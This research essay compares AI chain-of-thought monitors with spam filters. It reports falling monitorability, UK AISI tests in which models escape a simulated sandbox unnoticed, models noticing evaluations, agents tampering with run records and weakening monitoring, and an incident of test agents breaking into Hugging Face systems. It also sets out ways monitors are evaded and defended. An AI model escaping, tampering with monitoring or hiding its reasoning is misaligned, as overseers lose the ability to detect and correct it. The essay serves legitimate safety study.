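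Both sides agreed that monitorability had fallen. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's "substantial decrease" from previous models. Even the monitor that read everything did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the drop.

OpenAI's researchers attributed Astra's drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. They said that the model used only a little recurrent depth and that they had not trained directly on its chain of thought. Critics doubted that ordinary progress could explain so large a drop. Sify reports that the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka thought the link to recurrent depth was much weaker than some headlines suggested, and that no public evidence confirmed it.

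The cause determines what anyone can do about the change. Developers could agree not to use a particular architecture, but they are unlikely to agree to stop making models more intelligent. Redwood Research proposed that companies publish independently checked reports on whether a new method raises no-reasoning capability more than it raises general capability. Such reports could have settled much of the argument about Astra, since outsiders couldn't run the comparison themselves.

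*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after the system card, conceded that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". The essay gives three causes. Models have become smarter when working without written reasoning, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

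Pachocki also wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, or more likely to act as people intend. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, also raises the possibility that models are getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Whether undetected misbehavior rises or falls depends on how much each of these changes. Suppose an old model misbehaves in ten of 10,000 runs and its monitor catches nine of them, while a new model misbehaves in five of 10,000 runs and its monitor catches three. The new model misbehaves half as often, but the number of undetected cases doubles from one to two.

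A further difficulty is that some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from reading its chain of thought. A few days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

### What makes models harder to monitor

In November, OpenAI researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). It examines how the two proxies respond to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on a huge collection of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models.

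No-reasoning capability rose as the pretrained model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lowering perplexity is the whole purpose of pretraining, so developers can't avoid this cause without giving up on better models.

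Some changes in architecture also raised no-reasoning capability, so critics in the Astra dispute were right that architecture can matter. OpenAI was also right that this capability can rise without any change in architecture. The finding doesn't show how much of Astra's no-reasoning capability came from its architecture.

Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability, although reinforcement learning sharply reduced it in the March experiment. That experiment used one small model trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewards a model for following instructions about style. Training on more varied tasks may teach a model to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning. If this guess is right, rising controllability would be an example of the spillover from outputs to reasoning that Korbak and colleagues had warned about.

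The researchers call both proxies imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. This decline in monitorability is drift in Dalvi and colleagues' sense, because it would happen even if nobody ran a monitor.

### UK AISI's tests before release

UK AISI tests models from several companies before their release, so its results are a useful check on OpenAI's measurements of its own models. In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that oversight would become harder, though Jordan Taylor of the institute thought it was "pretty decent" for the time being. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that some of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

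A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written reasoning, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

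The first test used competition problems, and the times are estimates of how long each would take a student who does well in such competitions. UK AISI ran an earlier test of this kind for Astra's system card and cautioned that its estimate might be too high, because similar problems could have been in the training data. Mathematics is also an unusually well-practised skill for these models, so a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan sabotage that would take a person 40 minutes in the same way.

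In the second test, researchers told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The figures in the table come from the sandbox with the weakest protection. For Mythos 5.2, they come from a version that Anthropic had not yet released, with its safeguards switched off.

They also leave out runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of the other 36%, or about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the right measure of the monitor, while 16% is closer to how often this model would escape unnoticed if someone asked it to. Neither figure measures how often it would try without being asked.

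UK AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Longer reasoning would help the monitor because it gives the model more chances to slip. If a model has a 5% chance of slipping in every 1,000 words, and slips are independent, it has a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 words without a slip but only a 21% chance of getting through 30,000.

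By the same calculation, that protection could disappear quickly. A model with a 1% chance of slipping in each 1,000 words would get through 30,000 words without a slip 74% of the time. Developers who track only short chains of thought would see its success rate rise slightly, from 95% to 99%, so they should measure controllability at the lengths that dangerous tasks would require.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know about a monitor. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, tests may overstate or understate how monitorable they are in ordinary use.

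Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their runs and weaken internal monitoring, although their reasoning about this remained transparent. METR found no evidence that the agents had altered their reasoning records.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

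### When a task needs written reasoning

The best reason to keep relying on chains of thought is still that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues argue that the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably take extended planning, so a model would have to either reveal its plan or write it in a private code. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand their reasoning. A model would have to be able to both write and read a private code, and training on final answers gives it no particular reason to develop one.

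So far, the evidence on Astra supports this. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes get past a monitor that read only its reasoning, but found no such case on tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning. In another test, researchers gave Astra a maths problem to solve while it worked on something else. Astra solved the problem, but a monitor that read everything and looked for irrelevant mathematics detected this every time.

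That test favoured the monitor, which was set up to look for a specific kind of reasoning. Mathematics is also easy to recognise in the middle of an unrelated task, whereas planning to misuse a company's database might look much like planning to maintain it.

Korbak and colleagues' warning that models may write out only the innocent part of their reasoning therefore still applies. Most of the work in a harmful project may be ordinary, such as understanding how a program is organised, so the protection depends on how much hidden reasoning the harmful part needs, which may be much less than the whole task needs.

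Newer models weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument. On mathematics of the difficulty UK AISI tested, earlier models could handle six minutes' worth without writing, and newer ones can handle 40. Tasks between those two lengths no longer require written reasoning. The argument still holds for harder tasks, but it covers fewer tasks with each generation. It also never covered harmful actions that take little thought, and these become more common as people give agents more access.

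An agent that works with files and other programs can store intermediate results there and read them back later, so its chain of thought is no longer its only working memory. A monitor that also reads the agent's actions and files could still see those results. This is one reason to expect monitors that read everything to stay effective longer than those that read only the reasoning, although Astra's scores show that even these monitors decline.

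A developer could measure how much protection remains by testing whether the model can do each of a list of harmful tasks without writing out its reasoning. For tasks it can do this way, a clean chain of thought is little evidence of good behaviour. For the others, the developer would still have to check whether the reasoning the model must write down would reveal what it is doing. Nobody has published such tests across several generations of models, so the mathematics results are only a rough substitute.

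### Reasoning that leaves the text and spam that moved into images

When spammers put a sales pitch in a picture, even a better text filter could not detect it. Similarly, a better reasoning monitor can't detect reasoning that a model never wrote. In both cases, the number of suspicious texts falls but the amount of bad behaviour doesn't.

But spammers still had to show the picture to the recipient, so email providers could examine it too. A model's internal reasoning has no human recipient, so nothing forces it into a form that people can understand. Developers can access the numbers inside the network, much as providers could access the image file, but that access does not guarantee that they can interpret the numbers.

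Spammers also had to do extra work to vary their images, whereas developers save money and shorten users' waits when models reason without writing, because each token takes computing time. Unless developers choose to pay for written reasoning, competition will probably lead models to do more of their reasoning outside the text, whether or not monitors improve. This forecast is consistent with OpenAI's November conclusion and with UK AISI's view that the trend will not reverse by itself.

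## Which defences carry over: retraining, ensembles and choice of features

As long as models write out some of their reasoning, developers can try to make the monitors that read it harder to evade. Researchers have tested several defences against evasion on spam filters, and a few on language models. The language models in these tests either answered users or blocked dangerous requests and answers. None monitored another model's reasoning, so any conclusion about reasoning monitors is a forecast.

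### Retraining on attacked messages

The good word attacks that Lowd and Meek tested cut the amount of spam their filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. To find out whether retraining could undo the damage, they split 10,000 test messages into two halves and added good words to the spam in both. They retrained each filter on one half and tested it on the other. The new messages were few compared with the 500,000 the filters had already learned from, so Lowd and Meek tried including up to 100 copies of each and kept the number that worked best. The last two columns show the change in blocked spam compared with no attack:

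| Filter | Good words | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First found | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Best | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | First found | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | Best | −99.9% | −0.15% |

Retraining restored nearly all the performance the filters had lost, and they also did slightly better on spam without good words. But Lowd and Meek did not build a new word list against the retrained filters. The mail used for retraining and the mail used for testing contained words from the same lists, so the filters faced an attack they had already learned. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The first list had taken a few thousand queries, and nothing in the test suggests that a second would take many more.

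Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found the same benefit and the same limit. Adding ten good words to half of the spam in a filter's training mail raised the filter's recall by 32% when half of the spam in the test mail contained 500 good words. With 30 words instead of ten, good words began to make a message more likely to be caught. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that this only works if new spam uses the same good words as the training spam.

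Language-model developers have the same problem. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares training against known attacks to a game of whack-a-mole, because attackers keep finding new ones. Retraining should therefore also repair known weaknesses in reasoning monitors, but how long a repair lasts depends on how quickly attackers adapt.

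### How often to retrain

A simple model shows what matters. Suppose defenders need a time $d$ to respond to a new tactic:

$$d = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{redeploy}}$$

Suppose also that attackers need a time $a$ to find another tactic once the old one stops working. Each tactic then works for a time $d$, followed by a time $a$ in which nothing works, so attackers can evade the monitor for a share of the time equal to

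$$\frac{d}{d+a}$$

If defenders take $d = 7$ days to block a new tactic and attackers take $a = 21$ days to find the next one, the monitor is open to evasion a quarter of the time. If attackers also need only 7 days, about as long as spammers took to adapt to some of Hotmail's techniques, it is open half the time. If attackers look for the next tactic while the current one still works, the share of time it is open rises to $d/a$, or to 100% if $a$ is shorter than $d$.

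Retraining on a fixed schedule adds an average delay of half the interval. Suppose developers take 30 days to notice a new tactic, 5 to label examples and 1 to redeploy. With monthly retraining, the full response takes about 51 days. Weekly retraining cuts that to about 40, but noticing the tactic in 10 days cuts it to 31 even if retraining stays monthly. Noticing is probably the slowest step for a reasoning monitor, because no users see the transcripts it misses and report them, as email users do with spam.

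An ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several classifiers, may help developers notice sooner when performance is declining. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues, 2009) describes an ensemble that detects when its performance may be declining and then retrains itself. On spam blogs, it needed far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule and kept its accuracy without new labels from people. But an ensemble can't learn from its own labels about a tactic that fools every member, so developers of a reasoning monitor would still need people to check some transcripts.

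Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to shorten the labelling step for classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Developers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted content, then use it to generate artificial training examples. They still have to notice a new threat, but they can then revise the constitution and generate more examples without first collecting many real attacks.

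Developers should also keep old attacks in the training data, because spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game went back to good words once the filter no longer adjusted for them. The data also needs recent innocent transcripts. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that a filter trained on new spam and old legitimate mail blocked too much new legitimate mail.

### Retraining the monitor and training the model

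Developers could use the same flagged transcripts to retrain a monitor or to train the monitored model. Retraining the monitor changes only the classifier, but training the model on the monitor's verdicts rewards the model for passing, so the training optimises against the monitor as an attacker would.

In the simple model above, $a$ is very short for such an attacker. If a training run finds a new way to pass within hours and developers need days to respond, the monitor is open to evasion nearly all the time. The spam record offers little evidence that retraining the monitor between rounds would eventually make it impossible to evade, since Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game never stabilised.

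Retraining should therefore work best against drift and against outside users, whose attempts a provider can limit. It is poorly suited to training pressure, which a developer can reduce directly by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward.

### Adding new tests and keeping the old ones

SpamAssassin is a kind of ensemble. It combines hundreds of scored tests, and developers can add a test for a new trick without removing the old ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, examined whether adding tests makes a filter harder to evade. They divided 619 SpamAssassin tests into six groups and added one group at a time, without changing the threshold or the weights of earlier tests. A simulated spammer knew every score and could lower any of them, with the effort measured by the size of the reduction.

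In this set-up, the effort needed to disguise a message equals the gap between its score and the threshold. If a spam message scores 7 and the threshold is 5, disguising it takes about 2 units of effort. If new tests add 1.5 to the score, it takes about 3.5 units, and a spammer for whom delivery is worth only 3 gives up.

The filter generally improved as Biggio and colleagues added tests, even when the spammer adapted to all of them. When the spammer still used disguises made for the previous set of tests, the new tests caught most of the spam that had been getting through. With the larger sets, the spammer did worse with these outdated disguises than with none, presumably because the disguises cost money and no longer worked.

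The groups were arbitrary because SpamAssassin's documentation did not say when developers added each test. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving a filter more evidence of any kind, which isn't quite the same as the effect of responding to a particular trick.

Keeping old tests also stops spammers from returning to an old tactic. Guerra and colleagues found that older SpamAssassin releases still did best on 40% of spam in 2010. Developers of reasoning monitors could likewise keep an old monitor running alongside its replacement, at least until its false positives or running costs outweigh its benefits.

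### Why the members have to fail differently

Biggio and colleagues also tested whether splitting the same evidence among several classifiers makes evasion harder. They compared one classifier that used all the SpamAssassin tests with ensembles of three and eleven classifiers, most of which used only some of them. An ensemble blocked a message if any member did, so a spammer had to get past every member.

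When the spammer could change the result of one test, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam and the ensembles missed 35% to 45%. But before any attack, the single classifier was two to three times better on a measure that weighted blocking a legitimate message 100 times as heavily as missing a spam message.

Much of this disadvantage comes from false positives, which add up when any member can block a message. If $n$ members make independent mistakes and each has a false positive rate $q$, the rate for the ensemble is

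$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Eleven members that each block 1% of legitimate mail would together block about 10% of it. Reducing the total to 1% would require each member to block only about 0.09%, which means a higher threshold and lower recall. Biggio and colleagues trained their members to be especially cautious for this reason.

An ensemble helps most when its members miss different things. The chance that two monitors both miss a bad run is

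$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad runs get past both. If they always miss the same runs, 20% get past both and the second monitor adds nothing. An attack can sharply increase the share that gets past both, because an attacker looking for text that passes one monitor may find text that also passes the other.

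In Hotoğlu and colleagues' tests, replacing the words that one neural filter scored as most suspicious also fooled DistilBERT, a different kind of network. Two language models with different names may have learned from much of the same web text, and if they also follow the same instructions, they probably miss many of the same attacks. Adding a monitor that reads the agent's actions should therefore help more than adding another copy of one that reads its reasoning.

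How an ensemble combines its members also matters. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) cites evidence against ensembles, including identity checks that combined several physical traits but that an impostor could pass by faking only one. This can happen when a system adds up scores, because one very convincing score can outweigh the others.

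### Classifiers that protect language models

Anthropic has used ensembles to stop users from getting dangerous information out of its models. Its 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked the answer while the model was writing it, and the input classifier could also catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because the earlier system was vulnerable when it judged outputs in isolation. This is consistent with the result that splitting evidence makes evasion harder, because splitting only helps if each member of the ensemble can recognise a bad item from its own share of the evidence. Some answers look harmless unless the reader knows the question, so a classifier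 that sees only half of such a conversation may have no sign of harm to detect.

The successor also saves computing power by working in two stages. Lightweight classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to more demanding ones. If a first-stage check uses 1 unit of computing power, a second-stage check uses 100, and 1% of traffic reaches the second stage, the average is 2 units instead of 100. Perez and Sharma's whole system used a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that read every conversation in full. It refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

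An attacker can evade a two-stage system by beating either stage, which wasn't true of the spam ensembles. The second stage checks only the items that the first one flags, so if the first catches 99% of bad items and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging items, and its false positives matter less because the second stage checks them.

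In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got all eight dangerous questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that a layered system can withstand determined people while refusing very few requests. It doesn't measure the system's recall, since an attack that got seven good answers would not have counted as a success. The attackers were people, who make far fewer attempts than a training run can, so the result carries over best to monitors that face outside users.

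### Spreading weight across features

A filter that relies heavily on a few features is easy to evade once an attacker finds them. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores 5 or more, and a spam message has four suspicious features whose weights add up to 10. If the weights are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the spammer only has to remove the first feature, but if each weight is 2.5, the spammer has to remove three.

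Biggio and colleagues used a measure of how evenly a filter spreads its weights, based on earlier work by Kolcz and Teo. Let $F(k)$ be the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to the $k$ heaviest of $n$ features. Evenness is then

$$E = \frac{2}{n-1}\left[n - \sum_{k=1}^{n} F(k)\right]$$

It is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all features have the same weight. The weights 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.4.

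SpamAssassin's developers adjusted its weights by hand to make the filter more robust, and those weights scored 0.601. Weights that two standard learning methods chose for the same tests scored 0.2 and 0.147. The hand-adjusted filter was slightly less accurate on ordinary mail but held up much better against an attacker who knew all the weights. It lost this advantage when the attacker had only a rough idea of which tests mattered most, and the learned weights did better with a random choice of tests.

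Developers can also even out the weights by training several classifiers and averaging them. Biggio and colleagues trained each one on a random sample of the mail or on a random subset of the features. Neither method helped every filter. Sampling the mail worked better for filters that used words, while sampling the features worked better for SpamAssassin's tests, a few of which were much more informative than the rest.

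Evenly spread weights may also be a poor guide to robustness in general. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, trained 200 linear filters and found almost no correlation between how even a filter's weights were and how many changes were needed to evade it. They suggest that the measure fails because it ignores the data. For instance, a filter may spread its weight over many words that hardly ever appear in spam, which doesn't make the spam harder to disguise.

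Globerson and Roweis (2006) raised a related objection in *Nightmare at Test Time*, that general methods for spreading weight can't target robustness to a specific kind of change. Their own method trains a classifier to cope with feature deletion, where an attacker hides some of the evidence, for example by misspelling suspicious words. It prepares the classifier for the worst case by measuring how well it would do without the features that help it most. If three features contribute 4, 1 and 1 to a message's score, losing the strongest leaves 2, whereas if each contributes 2, losing one leaves 4.

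A language model has no short list of word weights to even out, but developers could still test whether a monitor relies too heavily on a few clues. They could delete the most incriminating sentence from each bad transcript and measure how much less often the monitor flags the transcripts. A large drop would suggest that the monitor depends on open admissions, which were the first thing to disappear when Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning.

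### Choosing features that are hard to change

Engineers often reduce a filter to its most useful features to make it faster. This can leave accuracy on ordinary mail unchanged while making the filter easier to evade, because the attacker has fewer features to change. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the set of features $\theta$ that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta)$$

where $G$ is accuracy on ordinary mail, $S$ is the average number of changes needed to evade the filter, and $\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts. Suppose one set has an accuracy of 0.98 and takes 3 changes to evade, while another has an accuracy of 0.97 and takes 8. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $S$ scaled so that its highest value is 1, the first scores about 1.17 and the second 1.47, so the method picks the second.

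They tested this on spam with up to 499 words as features. Their method caught significantly more altered spam than ordinary feature selection did, with no significant loss on unaltered mail. It delayed evasion but did not prevent it. An attacker who knew which words the filter used and changed up to 20 words per message could still get past it almost every time, even after practising only on a copy trained on 500 emails.

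The same method improved a detector of malicious PDF files, although some of the differences were too noisy to be sure of. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can't easily remove them without breaking the file. The method mainly chose features that were more common in malicious files, so an attacker would have had to remove objects to evade the detector.

This distinction between adding and removing should matter for reasoning monitors too. A model can easily add reassuring sentences to its chain of thought, so a monitor should give them little weight. Removing a step is harder when the model needs to write it down to do the task.

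### Judging a message in parts

Jorgensen and colleagues tried to stop good words from cancelling out suspicious ones by dividing each message into parts and calling it spam if any part looked like spam. If $x_j$ is part $j$ of a message, the probability that the whole message is ham is

$$P(\text{ham}) = \prod_j P(\text{ham} \mid x_j)$$

Suppose two innocent parts each have a 0.99 probability of being innocent, and one suspicious part has a probability of 0.05. These multiply to about 0.05, and adding innocent text outside the suspicious part can't raise the result.

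Their most successful method sorted a message's words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups and treated each group as a part. They also tried cutting each message in half. These are the results with good words added to half of the spam, so a filter that missed all the altered messages could still have a recall of about 0.5:

| Filter | Recall with no good words | Recall with 500 good words |
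|---|---|---|
| Parts sorted by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression on whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine on whole message | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes on whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |

A simpler defence is to ignore innocent words. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this with logistic regression. Adding innocent words to spam then had no effect, but the filter caught at most 72% of spam, so these words are useful evidence even though spammers can exploit them.

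When spammers scattered good words through the message, the share of spam caught by the version of the defence that cut messages in half fell to 50.6%. When the attacker knew the training data and the chosen features, and added every good word the filter used, even the best version caught only 74% of spam, and nearly a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated in that case.

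A reasoning monitor could score each section of a long transcript and flag the run if any section looked bad. This should help against dilution, where a model hides one bad step among hundreds of ordinary ones. But false positives would add up again. If a transcript has 100 sections and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them independently, it flags about 10% of innocent transcripts. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the monitor needs context to judge each section. The method doesn't help against omission, because a transcript that leaves out the bad step has no suspicious section.

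### Reading activations as well as text

Perez and Sharma's system combines classifiers that read text with linear probes that read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it has the same form as an early spam filter. Running it takes very little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. Adding probes to the ensemble made it more robust and reduced the compute it needed.

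This fits the rule that ensemble members should fail in different ways. An outside user who finds wording that fools a text classifier can't see the activations, and the same wording may not fool the probe. The classifier and the probe aren't fully independent, though, because the user's words affect both.

Training pressure is harder for probes to withstand because training can change the activations directly. Lowd and Meek also showed how easily an attacker with enough feedback can work out a linear classifier. Perez and Sharma's attackers didn't have that power, so their result doesn't show that probes would keep working as part of a reward. If used only for detection, probes may be most useful when a model writes down little of its reasoning, since they don't depend on the written text.

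### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues studied whether language models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, and gave them no special training against the attacks. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels:

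| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If attempts are independent, the chance of success on each one falls from about 9% at the lowest level to about 4% at the highest. An attacker who loses access after five tries would then succeed 38% of the time at the lowest level and 20% at the highest.

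More reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. On arithmetic problems with misleading instructions, attacks almost always failed once the model reasoned long enough. The same was true in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. More reasoning helped much less with questions that could have either a harmful or an innocent purpose. Attackers could rephrase these until answering no longer clearly broke a rule, and Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of the result to disagreement about what counted as harmful. They also found that an attacker can sometimes make a model reason less, which leaves it more vulnerable.

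These models are nearly two years old, and they were answering questions, not acting as monitors. If the pattern holds for monitors, longer reasoning should help more with a specific question, such as whether an agent edited the tests it had to pass, than with a vague instruction to look for bad behaviour. Longer reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a more capable monitor did only slightly better when the agent's reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. Because long reasoning is expensive, developers would probably save it for transcripts that a cheaper monitor had already flagged.

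### Noisy and withheld feedback

A defender can make some verdicts wrong at random, but, as Lowd and Meek expected, an attacker can repeat each query and take the most common answer. If each verdict is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the majority of an odd number $n$ of verdicts is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\,\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$$

With an error rate of 20%, repeating each query fifteen times reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 0.4%. An attack that took 4,262 queries would then take about 64,000, which is inconvenient but feasible for a spammer with many accounts. The filter would also misclassify a fifth of everybody's mail.

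Adding errors only near the threshold would harm fewer users, but Lowd and Meek point out that it could help the attacker. If repeated queries get inconsistent answers, the attacker learns that the message is close to the threshold, which is where the good word attack needs to start.

In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed using randomness to hide information about a classifier. Two years later, they wrote that this work had relied on unrealistic assumptions and had not led to clear conclusions. Keeping the random errors the same each time a message returns would stop an attacker from averaging them out, but the classifier would still misjudge some messages because of them.

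Giving the attacker no answer works better, because repeating the query then reveals nothing. In Biggio and colleagues' 2010 experiments, attackers who knew less about a word-based filter had to change more words per message to do the same moderate damage. An attacker who knew all the weights had to change fewer than 20 words, one with a partly wrong ranking of the words more than 60, and one who knew only which words were good or bad more than 400.

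A provider can't always hide the monitor's decisions, since a user notices when the system refuses a request. It could block only the most dangerous requests immediately and record other flags for later review. If it closes an account after 1,000 requests, the user learns that something was wrong but not which requests the monitor flagged. But some harmful requests succeed before anybody acts, and innocent users may not find out why they lost access.

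Secrecy also has little value if attackers can practise on a good copy, as the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study did with 500 emails. A monitor built from a widely available language model and predictable instructions may be easy to copy. To benefit from secrecy, providers would need to keep at least one member of the ensemble private.

Developers have more control over what reaches the monitored model. If a monitor flags a step, the system can discard the flagged text and start again from the same point without telling the model why. The model then has no verdict in its context to learn from during the task. But if the developer later trains the model on the attempts that passed, the verdicts still influence it.

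## Where the comparison with spam breaks down

The forecasts so far compare a reasoning monitor to a spam filter and the model it watches to a spammer. Neither comparison is exact, and the differences make the monitor's job harder than the filter's in some ways and easier in others.

### Who notices a miss

When a filter misses a spam message, the recipient sees it and can report it. Each report is a free labeled example of the kind of message the filter gets wrong. False positives are harder to notice because many people never look in their spam folder. A commenter on *Today is my six year mark* (MSDN Blogs, 2010), a post by a professional spam fighter, noticed that some anti-spam companies counted only the false positives that customers reported.

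A reasoning monitor has the opposite problem, because reviewers discover false alarms when they check flagged runs, but nobody looks at most of the runs that passed. This is worse, since the developer may never find the misses they most need to learn from.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an internal alert. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports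 that outside researchers discovered months later that OpenAI agents were behind a May attack on RubyGems, a software service.

A spam filter checks all incoming mail, but a reasoning monitor checks only the runs that a developer connects it to. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's reasoning monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack.

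Developers have some substitutes for user reports, such as people who work alongside an agent and can notice its misbehaviour as email users notice spam. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that most misaligned behaviour did no damage to the system, largely because the programmers dealt with it as it happened. When agents run unattended, no one is there to do this.

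Developers can also set the equivalent of a spam trap. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution can pass, so an agent that passes it has almost certainly cheated. A third option is to look for unusual behaviour without labels. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents and highlights actions much more common in one group than in another, though a person still has to decide whether those actions are bad.

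### A million items

Suppose a spam filter checks a million emails, of which 450,000 are spam, and a monitor checks a million agent runs, of which ten are harmful. Both have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Spam filter | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 450,000 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 427,500 | 9.5 |
| False flags | 550 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.9% | 0.9%, or about 1 in 106 |
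| All flags | 428,050 | about 1,010 |
| All flags if recall halves | 214,300 | about 1,005 |

If the spam filter's recall halves, its flags also fall by half, which any operator would notice, but the same loss of recall reduces the monitor's flags by only about five in a thousand. The number of false flags would typically vary by about 30 from one batch of a million runs to the next, so the operator could easily miss the decline. Reviewers who checked every flag would see confirmed cases fall from nine or ten to about five, but that could also mean the model was behaving better.

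Security researchers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most such systems that work without a list of known attacks flag about one innocent event in 100. Very few achieve one in 1,000, the rate in the example. The monitor would need a rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

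The share of flags that are correct also depends much more on how common bad items are for the monitor than for the spam filter. Fawcett describes a mailbox in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. More than 99.7% of the example filter's flags would be correct at either extreme. If harmful runs rose from ten to 100 in a million, the share of the monitor's flags that were correct would rise from one in 106 to about one in 12. A share measured on one company's traffic may therefore be of little use to another company.

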